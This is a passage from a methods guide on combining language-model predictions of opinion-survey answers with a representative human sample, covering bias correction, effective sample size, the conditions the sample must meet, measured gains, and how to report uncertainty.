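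Suppose the model's predictions average 56% support across a census file. In a random sample of 500 people, the predictions average 55%, but only 46% of the sample supports the policy. The predictions are therefore 9 points too high on average in the sample, and subtracting 9 points from 56% gives an estimate of 47%. If the model's predictions were another 20 points higher for everyone, the estimate would be the same, because the correction would also grow by 20 points.

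The estimate is more precise than the survey alone if the errors vary less than the answers do. When the file is much larger than the survey and the predictions are on the right scale, the survey is worth about

n / (1 − R²)

interviews, where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model explains. An R² of 0.10 makes 1,000 interviews worth about 1,110, and an R² of 0.40 makes them worth about 1,670.

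The human sample has to meet several conditions:

- It must represent the target population, either as a random sample or after weighting for how people were chosen. The method does not correct for people who refuse to take part.
- It must cover the same population as the large file and record traits in the same way.
- The model must not have been trained on the answers used to correct it, unless the user splits the sample and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.
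- It must be large enough for a stable average error, including within any subgroup that the user reports separately. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that the usual formulas became noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 people.

Wei and Zhu measured the gains for 83 questions from two US surveys, using traits recorded in the ACS. On average, conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey data gave the same gain as conducting 12.2% more interviews for health questions and 7.5% more for opinion questions. The best language models gave the same gain as only 2.6% and 2.8% more interviews. For the 2022 GSS, which had 3,544 respondents, 2.8% is about 100 interviews. Gains were usually even smaller for relationships, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age and education.

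The language models were small or about a year old, and stronger ones may do better. But even conventional models trained on many past answers gained little on most questions, which suggests a limit to how well age, income and similar traits can predict a person's opinions. Better predictions would probably require more information about each person.

Language models are most useful for questions that have no past answers. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.44, about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. When trained on 5,000 people, the conventional model reached 0.49.

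Adding predictions from a badly scaled model can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone. If the predictions vary as much as people's answers and correlate with them at 0.4, the variance of the errors is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the variance of the answers. Multiplying every prediction by 0.4 first would reduce this to 0.84. Before paying for predictions on a whole census file, a user should compare the variance of the errors with that of the answers on a pilot sample. If the errors vary almost as much as the answers, the money is better spent on more interviews.

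### Reporting what remains uncertain

A margin of error calculated from a thousand simulated answers measures only the randomness of the model's output. Prediction-powered inference, which combines the model's answers with a human sample, gives a valid confidence interval as long as the sample represents the population. Without a human sample, the user should report how much the estimate changes with the wording of the prompt, the detail of the profiles and the choice of model. That range leaves out any error that all the versions share.

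It also helps to state how wrong the group answers would have to be to change the conclusion. In the weighting example, the estimate of 47% would reach 50% if real support were 69% among graduates instead of 60%, or 45% among other adults instead of 40%. An error of 5 points for the larger group is well within the range of errors found in the studies above, so the model's answers alone could not show which side has the majority.
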